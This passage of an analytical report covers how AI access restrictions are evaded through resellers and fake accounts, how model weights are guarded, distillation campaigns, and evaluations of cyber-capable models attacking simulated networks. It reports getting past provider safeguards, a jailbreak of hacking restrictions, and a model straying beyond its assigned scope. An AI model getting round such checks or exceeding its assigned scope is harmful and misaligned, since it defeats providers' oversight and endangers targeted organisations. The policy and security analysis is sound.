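These results do not show that blocking ChatGPT makes people use it more, because Chinese scientists often have to publish in English and so had more to gain from a program that improves their writing. If they would have used ChatGPT for 35 per cent of their preprints without the blocks, the blocks cut its use by more than a third and still left it twice as high as elsewhere. The comparison with other Asian countries, which was meant to address this problem, is evidence against a large hidden reduction. However, more than 80 per cent of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the result depends heavily on whether Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT about as much as, say,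 South Korean ones if it had not been blocked.

The classifier may also have made more mistakes with some authors than with others. It wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 per cent of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, with no sign of bias against blocked countries, but it could still have missed more of the real use in other countries. If it wrongly flags 3 per cent of abstracts everywhere and catches every use of ChatGPT in China, true use in China would be about 20 per cent. Use in the other countries could be equally high only if the classifier missed more than half of it. That could happen if native English speakers asked for lighter edits, or used ChatGPT for tasks other than writing abstracts. The study's tests can't rule this out, because the researchers chose the prompts themselves.

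Counting papers also makes a block look weaker than counting people would, because one author with an account can polish the abstract for the whole team. If each scientist independently has a 5 per cent chance of access, about 23 per cent of five-person teams would include at least one person with access.

The study provides good evidence that the blocks failed to keep ChatGPT away from scientists who wanted it. Its use was common in China within nine months of its release, and any delay before that was too short for the study to detect. Bao and colleagues warn that scientists may be more able or more willing to find workarounds than people in other jobs. They also cite research on digital piracy suggesting that restrictions can discourage casual users even when determined ones get through.

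### Checking owners and identities

American companies have since tightened their blocks. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps to block programs that connected to its models from unsupported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic began excluding companies based on who controls them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from China and other excluded regions had kept using its Claude models through subsidiaries elsewhere. It argues that such companies may have to share data or cooperate with their home countries' intelligence services, wherever they operate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the Financial Times had reported a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

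Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) explains that Anthropic's new rule covers companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in excluded regions. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Beijing parent therefore loses access, while one with a 40 per cent Chinese stake passes this test. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls this the first public move by a major American AI company to exclude customers by ownership, and says it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If that forecast was right, Chinese-owned companies had been openly buying a lot of access, and could now keep buying it only by hiding who they were.

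Individual users also face more checks. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) lists phone verification, foreign payment card requirements and live biometric checks, and finds that evasion services adapted to each. She adds that the Chinese government is not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models. So in practice, the barrier now comes mainly from the American side.

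An identity check does little to stop resellers if they can pay other people to pass it. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng reports payments of only a few dollars per account. The added cost of access depends on how long each account lasts. At $3 an account, resellers pay an extra $3 a month if Anthropic closes each account after a month, but about $90 a month if it closes each one after a day. Detecting resold accounts quickly may therefore raise costs much more than a stricter check at signup.

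### What buyers of resold access get

Qian found resellers offering access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the official price. This is surprising because smuggled chips cost more in China than abroad. Resellers' prices may be low partly because they don't always supply the model they advertise. Qian also suggests that records of customers' requests may have become a product in themselves, which others buy for purposes ranging from model training to fraud.

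*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what resellers deliver. It calls their services shadow APIs because they offer programs a connection to a well-known model without saying how they obtain it. Of 92 research projects from two AI conferences in 2024 that used language models through an API, 21 had used a reseller. A wider search found 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 papers, mostly by authors in places such as China. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing.

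The team tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. To identify a model, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In a trial where they knew which model was responding, this method identified it correctly 96 per cent of the time. Of the 24 resold models, 11 gave answers that matched a different model. For example, two resellers sold a model as OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. Some mismatches favoured the customer, as when two resellers advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash but seemed to provide the newer 2.5 version.

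Quality also varied. On mathematics and science questions, the three resellers' models scored an average of 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 percentage points below the official versions. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official service but about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. It had passed the identity test at all three, and Zhang and colleagues could not establish why it did so badly. Their results may not apply to the other 14 services or, because they tested no Claude models, to the Claude resellers of 2026.

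A low price can therefore be misleading. Someone who pays a tenth of the official price but gets the real model only half the time pays a fifth of the official price for each genuine answer. That is still cheap for a programmer who can run the code to check that it works. But a researcher who needs to report which model produced a result may get nothing of value, because they can't tell which answers are genuine.

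The size of China's market for resold Claude access is uncertain. An occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* cites a South Korean report of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide, but doesn't say how they were counted. Neither figure shows how many customers the resellers have.

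Resale also makes monitoring harder. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack through a resold account, the company's records may show only the name of a stranger who opened it for a dollar or two.

### Who gives up and who switches

A user has reason to get around a block if access is worth more to them than it costs. A good local substitute lowers the value of access, since the user gains only the blocked model's advantage over the local one. The figures in this table are invented.

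| User | Monthly value of access, no substitute | Monthly value of access, good local substitute | Monthly cost of getting around the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | $5 | $1 | $10 |
| Scientist | $100 | $5 | $10 |
| Large company | $50,000 | $5,000 | $205,000 |

The casual user gives up after a small nuisance, while the scientist keeps getting around the block until a good local model appears. Getting around it would cost the large company $5,000 in fees and effort, with a 2 per cent risk of losing contracts worth $10 million. The company has far more to lose than a scientist with a borrowed account, so it obeys the rule even without a substitute.

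The evidence about scientists is fairly good, but the evidence about casual users and Chinese-owned companies is thinner. The Italian and preprint studies cover programmers and scientists, so neither shows how many casual users give up when a chatbot is blocked. No one has published a count of the Chinese-owned companies that stopped using Claude after September 2025.

If a local substitute exists, low use of a blocked chatbot may only mean that people have switched. Suppose 300 people in a town would use ChatGPT if it were available. After a block, 60 of them get around it, 200 use a local chatbot and 40 use nothing. ChatGPT has lost 80 per cent of its users, but the number of people who use a chatbot has fallen by only 13 per cent. The block has mostly failed if the government wanted to keep people from using AI at all, but it has worked much better if the aim was to help local companies.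 Free Malaysia Today observes that ChatGPT's absence from China encouraged the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu.

Microsoft's estimates of market share fit this account. They put DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at about 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia (Euronews, 2026). American services face restrictions in these countries, or people there have limited access to foreign technology. However, ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, which could have made it popular without any block. Microsoft (2026) attributes DeepSeek's growth in Africa to promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei.

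A high market share also doesn't show that everyone switched. Belarus and Cuba had low AI use overall, so some people there may have gone without a chatbot, though poverty and slow internet could also explain the low use.

Chinese chatbots have not removed the demand for Claude. According to DT Next, Claude's buyers include scholars and engineers who prefer it to Chinese models for writing code. As Chinese models improve, the people who still pay resellers will increasingly be those with the most demanding uses. Some of them will be people Anthropic most wants to block, such as developers who distil Claude.

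## Guarding model weights against leaks, theft and distillation

Blocking access by country only works while the model stays on its provider's computers, so developers try to keep the weights of their best models secret. A rival without the weights can still train its own model on the original model's answers, which the developer has to give to its customers.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers only. It approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, and gave them the weights, not just hosted access. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reports that about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, in which people who download files also supply them to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s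 Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

By 4 March one user had run the smallest version of LLaMA in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer could provide. Researchers at Stanford soon built Alpaca by training LLaMA further on example answers from an OpenAI model. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the researchers withheld Alpaca's weights while they consulted Meta, and adds that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. After the leak, as with PGP, the restriction mainly delayed people who wanted to obey it.

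Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but such requests do little to stop people from running a model on a home computer. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes legal demands more effective against them.

The leak shows what happens when a company gives copies to many outsiders and relies on their promises. Suppose 1,000 people had the files and each independently had a 5 per cent chance per year of leaking them. The first leak would come after about a week on average, so it could have happened even if the recipients were fairly trustworthy. The leak is much weaker evidence about a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. If 50 employees have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking them, the first leak would come after 20 years on average.

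### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, examines how a company could keep its model weights secure. The weights are the most valuable thing to steal because producing them accounts for nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

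A thief needs suitable chips to run stolen weights. One terabyte of weights barely fits in the memory of a server with eight H200s. Such a server has a street price of about $900,000 in China, which is too much for most individuals but trivial for a state or a rival laboratory.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting flaws in old software to bribery, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

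| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security and login checks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a watch on all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
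| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

If each layer of security stopped nine attacks in ten, two layers would let through one attack in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. This assumes the layers fail independently, but a bribed administrator might get past several at once. RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security doesn't protect the weights if an engineer has left a copy on a less secure machine.

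RAND expects SL4 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, staff could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault, and some of the work would take years. The experts disagreed most about these levels. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Some believed SL3 measures would stop all attackers, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

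A company might protect its model weights less than the public would want. In a hypothetical case, a company leads its rivals by seven months and faces a 20 per cent chance each year that a theft will wipe out the lead, so it expects to lose 1.4 months a year. Security that halved the risk would reduce that loss by 0.7 months, which is worthwhile for the company only if it slows research by less than about three weeks a year. The public might accept a longer slowdown, because a thief could use the model to harm people who have no stake in the company's lead.

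### Where the companies stand, and what thieves have taken

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in 2026, sets requirements for data centres, but its publication doesn't show that any company meets them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened the protection of its weights against sophisticated non-state attackers, an aim close to RAND's SL3. Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help thieves.

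There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of hackers breaking into a company and taking a frontier model's weights. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, LLaMA, and arguably a second. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose head confirmed in January 2024 that someone at a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks began with people outside the companies that built the models who had received a copy.

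The lack of confirmed break-ins is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files can help a rival rebuild a capability even if the weights stay safe. According to a follow-up RAND report, this know-how is far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

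Criminals have also stolen access to hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thieves who took AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A company can also try to slow theft by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A frontier model's weights may fill terabytes, while the answers it sends to users are tiny. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to remove a one-terabyte file. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by two-thirds each year, an equivalent model would by then cost about a twentieth as much to build, and the stolen file would have lost most of its value.

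A popular chatbot can't operate within that limit. A text answer of 500 tokens is about two kilobytes, so one gigabyte a day allows 500,000 answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day must send two terabytes a day. A thief could take the weights in half a day by using all of that capacity, or in 50 days by hiding them in 1 per cent of the traffic.

The company can improve on this by limiting each server separately. If 1,000 servers share the work, each needs to send only two gigabytes a day. A thief who controls one server then needs 500 days to copy the weights, even if that server sends nothing else, though one who controls all of them still needs only half a day. Storing the weights less precisely can also shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and this cuts the 500 days to 125.

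The limit on outgoing data therefore has to be combined with measures that confine a thief to a few machines and detect unusual traffic. It also hinders the company's own transfers of new models between data centres. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data in its 2025 measures, so at least one large provider found a version it considered workable.

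### How distillation works

None of these measures stops a customer from reading the model's answers. To distil a stronger model into its own, a follower usually does four things:

1. It writes a large number of prompts on the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and records the answers, with as much of the reasoning as the model reveals.
3. It discards poor answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
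4. It trains its own model to produce the answers that remain.

The last step uses the same method as most language-model training. For a prompt *x* and a recorded answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training program adjusts the follower's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the follower's model gives to the next token in the stronger model's answer, given the prompt and the tokens so far. If training raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.5, the token's contribution to the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. After millions of such adjustments, the follower's model tends to answer similar prompts much as the stronger model would.

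Followers can also use the stronger model to grade their own model's attempts at tasks, then train their model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy, including abilities that nobody has tested for. Distillation requires the chips and engineers to build a capable model first, and that model then only approximates the original's behavior on the kinds of tasks the distiller queried. RAND still counts distillation among its 38 ways to steal weights.

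A partial barrier also works better against distillation than against theft. One successful theft supplies everything at once, but a distiller learns a little from each answer, so blocking half the traffic reduces what the follower gets. In that respect distillation is more like migration than software piracy. However, the recorded answers are ordinary text, and whoever has collected them can copy them freely. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also been buying logs of other people's legitimate conversations, which a provider can hardly prevent.

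### The campaigns of 2026

American developers made their accusations public in February 2026. In a letter to a House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That month, Google also said Chinese companies were harvesting its technology, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

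Anthropic published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives new totals for four of them.

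| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (June and July) |

The Alibaba figures suggest that the campaign continued after Anthropic's June accusation. Even if all 28.8 million earlier exchanges took place in May and early June, more than 120 million would remain for the following eight weeks, or over two million a day. Alternatively, Anthropic may have missed much of the earlier traffic.

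The number of exchanges a rival has with a model doesn't show how much the rival's own model learned, because not every exchange becomes a training example. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training systems. Such uses may still help a rival a great deal.

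The NSA, CISA and FBI joined the accusations in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, the five in the table plus StepFun (Zhipu appears under its other name, Z.AI). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

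Part of their case against DeepSeek doesn't fit the dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 first came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 only in August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later updates, but it can't have used it for the original R1, which made the company famous.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data gained through distillation. DeepSeek probably paid little for the answers. If an exchange yields 2,000 tokens at an assumed $15 per million, it costs three cents. At that price, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic had found by February would cost $4,500, and Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $4.5 million. The agencies' point makes more sense if the true cost means what DeepSeek would have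 spent to produce equally good data itself.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied by the time Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic later accused in September. Tian said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". China's government has rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures.

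Tian's first point is true, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method when developers use it on their own models. But the point is no defense against the charge of using fake accounts. Critics quoted more widely in the West complain instead that American developers themselves trained on other people's work without permission. That is relevant to whether those developers deserve sympathy, but not to whether distillation helped their rivals.

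### Catching distillers

Distillation on this scale is hard to hide completely. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, some 3,500 accounts produced almost three million exchanges a day, an average of one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. The agencies advise providers to look for use without normal human breaks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). To make each account's use look human, a distiller would need to spread its requests over far more accounts, each of which costs money to open and replace.

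Providers can also make the answers less useful for training by hiding some of the reasoning, varying the style or sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. But most suspects may be innocent. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 per cent of distillers but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and nearly 10,000 ordinary customers. Secretly giving all of them worse answers would mainly harm innocent customers, who would have no way of knowing about it.

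Better defences have at least diverted some distillers to other models. Anthropic said that Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced widely available model, but found its defences harder to defeat and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu could still learn from Opus, but it was copying an earlier generation. Moonshot reportedly made a similar switch, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to Google's and Meta's.

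Distillers can also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider that waits weeks after release to protect a model may be too late.

### How much capability distillation transfers

Distillation can work very well for a narrow skill. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported training a medium-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The trained model solved 72.6 per cent of problems from an American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model, it solved 47 per cent. DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all its reasoning, so a rival working through fake accounts might gain less.

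Broad ability is harder to transfer. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained several open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges liked the models' answers, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that starting with a better model would help more than further imitation.

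Both results are compatible with Anthropic's account that its rivals concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, where a follower can check many of the answers automatically. The Chinese laboratories also started with much stronger models than the Berkeley team did. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are almost 200 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of that number.

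### Does distillation explain China's small lag?

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so it doesn't prove that chip controls have failed. Just Security similarly concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Both claims could be true whether distillation accounted for a tenth of the progress or most of it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

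The delay formula for chip controls shows how large the effect of distillation could be. Suppose the controls triple a Chinese laboratory's costs and the cost of a capability falls threefold a year, which gives a delay of 12 months. If distillation halves the cost of catching up, the laboratory's costs are only 1.5 times what they would be without controls or distillation, and the delay falls to about four months. If distillation cuts the cost threefold, it cancels the delay entirely. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation may reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, which would make distillation very important.

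The unnamed sources inside DeepSeek estimated that a complete block would add three to six months to its gap, which also suggests a sizeable effect. DeepSeek had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dependence on American models. The companies' behaviour is further evidence, since they would hardly have kept thousands of fraudulent accounts running and risked public accusations for something of little use.

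A laboratory can't reach the frontier through distillation unless it has a strong model of its own. Chinese laboratories have trained such models and published many of their methods. A laboratory also can't overtake a competitor by distilling that competitor's models. If it takes a month to collect answers from a new model and two months to train on them and test the result, a laboratory that relied on distillation would always trail by at least three months.

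The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that a model's safeguards also limit what others can distill from it. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained K3 with a significant amount of data from Fable. K3 did well on coding tests but far worse than the best American models at attacking browsers and company networks. Fable's safeguards restrict its help with harmful hacking, and a distiller can't easily record answers that the model refuses to give. Moonshot may also have put less effort into those skills.

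Distillation probably accounts for a few months of some laboratories' progress, mostly in coding and similar skills, though the evidence for any exact figure is poor. It is unlikely to explain the small lag alone. Anthropic's argument about chips is only partly right. Collecting a model's answers takes few advanced chips, but training a large model on those answers takes many, so chip controls can slow distillation but not stop it.

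If the new defences hold in 2027, they will provide a better test of how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as the American agencies believe, Chinese models should fall further behind in coding and tool use, which distillers targeted most, than in skills that distillers largely ignored. A similar slowdown in every skill would instead suggest a shortage of chips.

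## The cyber-capable models withheld in 2026

A rival can't distil a model it can't query. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld some models, or some of their functions, from most customers because the models could find software flaws and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. The companies mainly wanted to give defenders time to repair their software first. In June the US government briefly imposed a much broader restriction.

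### From Mythos Preview to Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits to use the model on code they controlled, before it or a similar model became widely available. It also gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software.

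The security skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, not from security training, so any laboratory that improves its models at ordinary programming may end up with similar abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month. Digital Today reports that it succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on the hardest short tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, in two of ten attempts.

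Anthropic's model was still improving. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. This version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial control systems.

By June, Anthropic's two most capable models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the evening of 12 June, BIS told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. BIS cited a possible jailbreak, a way of getting the models to ignore their restrictions on hacking. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

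Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that Washington had previously applied export controls only to chips, never to a model itself. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the weights of the largest closed models, but BIS never enforced it. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, and on 1 July Fable returned, 19 days after the order. By then the administration had extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

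OpenAI took a narrower approach in September. It announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, then began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber functions. On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for selected customers of its restricted Daybreak Red programme. Security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using it, according to an OpenAI post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

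On 1 December, AISI reported what these models could do without their safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company. The network had modern defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

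A real company would have been harder to attack. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip the first stage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

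### How far behind open models are

The delay caused by these restrictions is easier to measure than the delay caused by chip controls. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, anyone who wanted to use it in April could have bought access immediately, so the restriction caused almost all of their wait for a substitute. A laboratory that wants to train its own model mainly loses the chance to distil Mythos Preview, and it would have trailed to some extent anyway.

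Open-weight models are the substitutes that matter most for misuse, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far they lag behind closed models by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, a simulation, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of a little under seven months. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations.

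Both comparisons are with models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the comparisons do not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well short of the newest closed models. It never took full control of a target in ExploitBench, a browser test, but scores also count earlier stages. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, summarising the South China Morning Post, gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

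The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The public versions of the closed models may refuse to help, so the practical gap for someone with no special access is smaller than these scores suggest.

An attacker can also make up for an unreliable model by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts are less useful against a real network whose owners notice the first failure. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found in March that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

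### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Mythos Preview. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports the company's claim that the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Z.ai kept the same base model and trained it further on practical tasks, and said the model's hacking ability had improved faster than expected.

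The table compares the scores. Those for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come from a social media post that Mediafax reproduces.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | Post in Mediafax |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | Post in Mediafax |
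| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57% | Post in Mediafax |
| Leading American models in July, average | Closed | 76% | ThreatCluster |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 agrees with the institutes' score, which is some reason to trust its score for GLM-5.3. But a company can train a model for a well-known test, and GLM-5.3 does less well on a broader measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so this puts it level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

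Two tests published in November found smaller gaps, but neither seems to have included Mythos Preview. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

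The security firm A Security tested seven models on web applications, planting 14 flaws in each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. Both models did as well as or better than the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek also strayed most often from the part of the application it had been told to examine, which would matter more to a defender than to an attacker.

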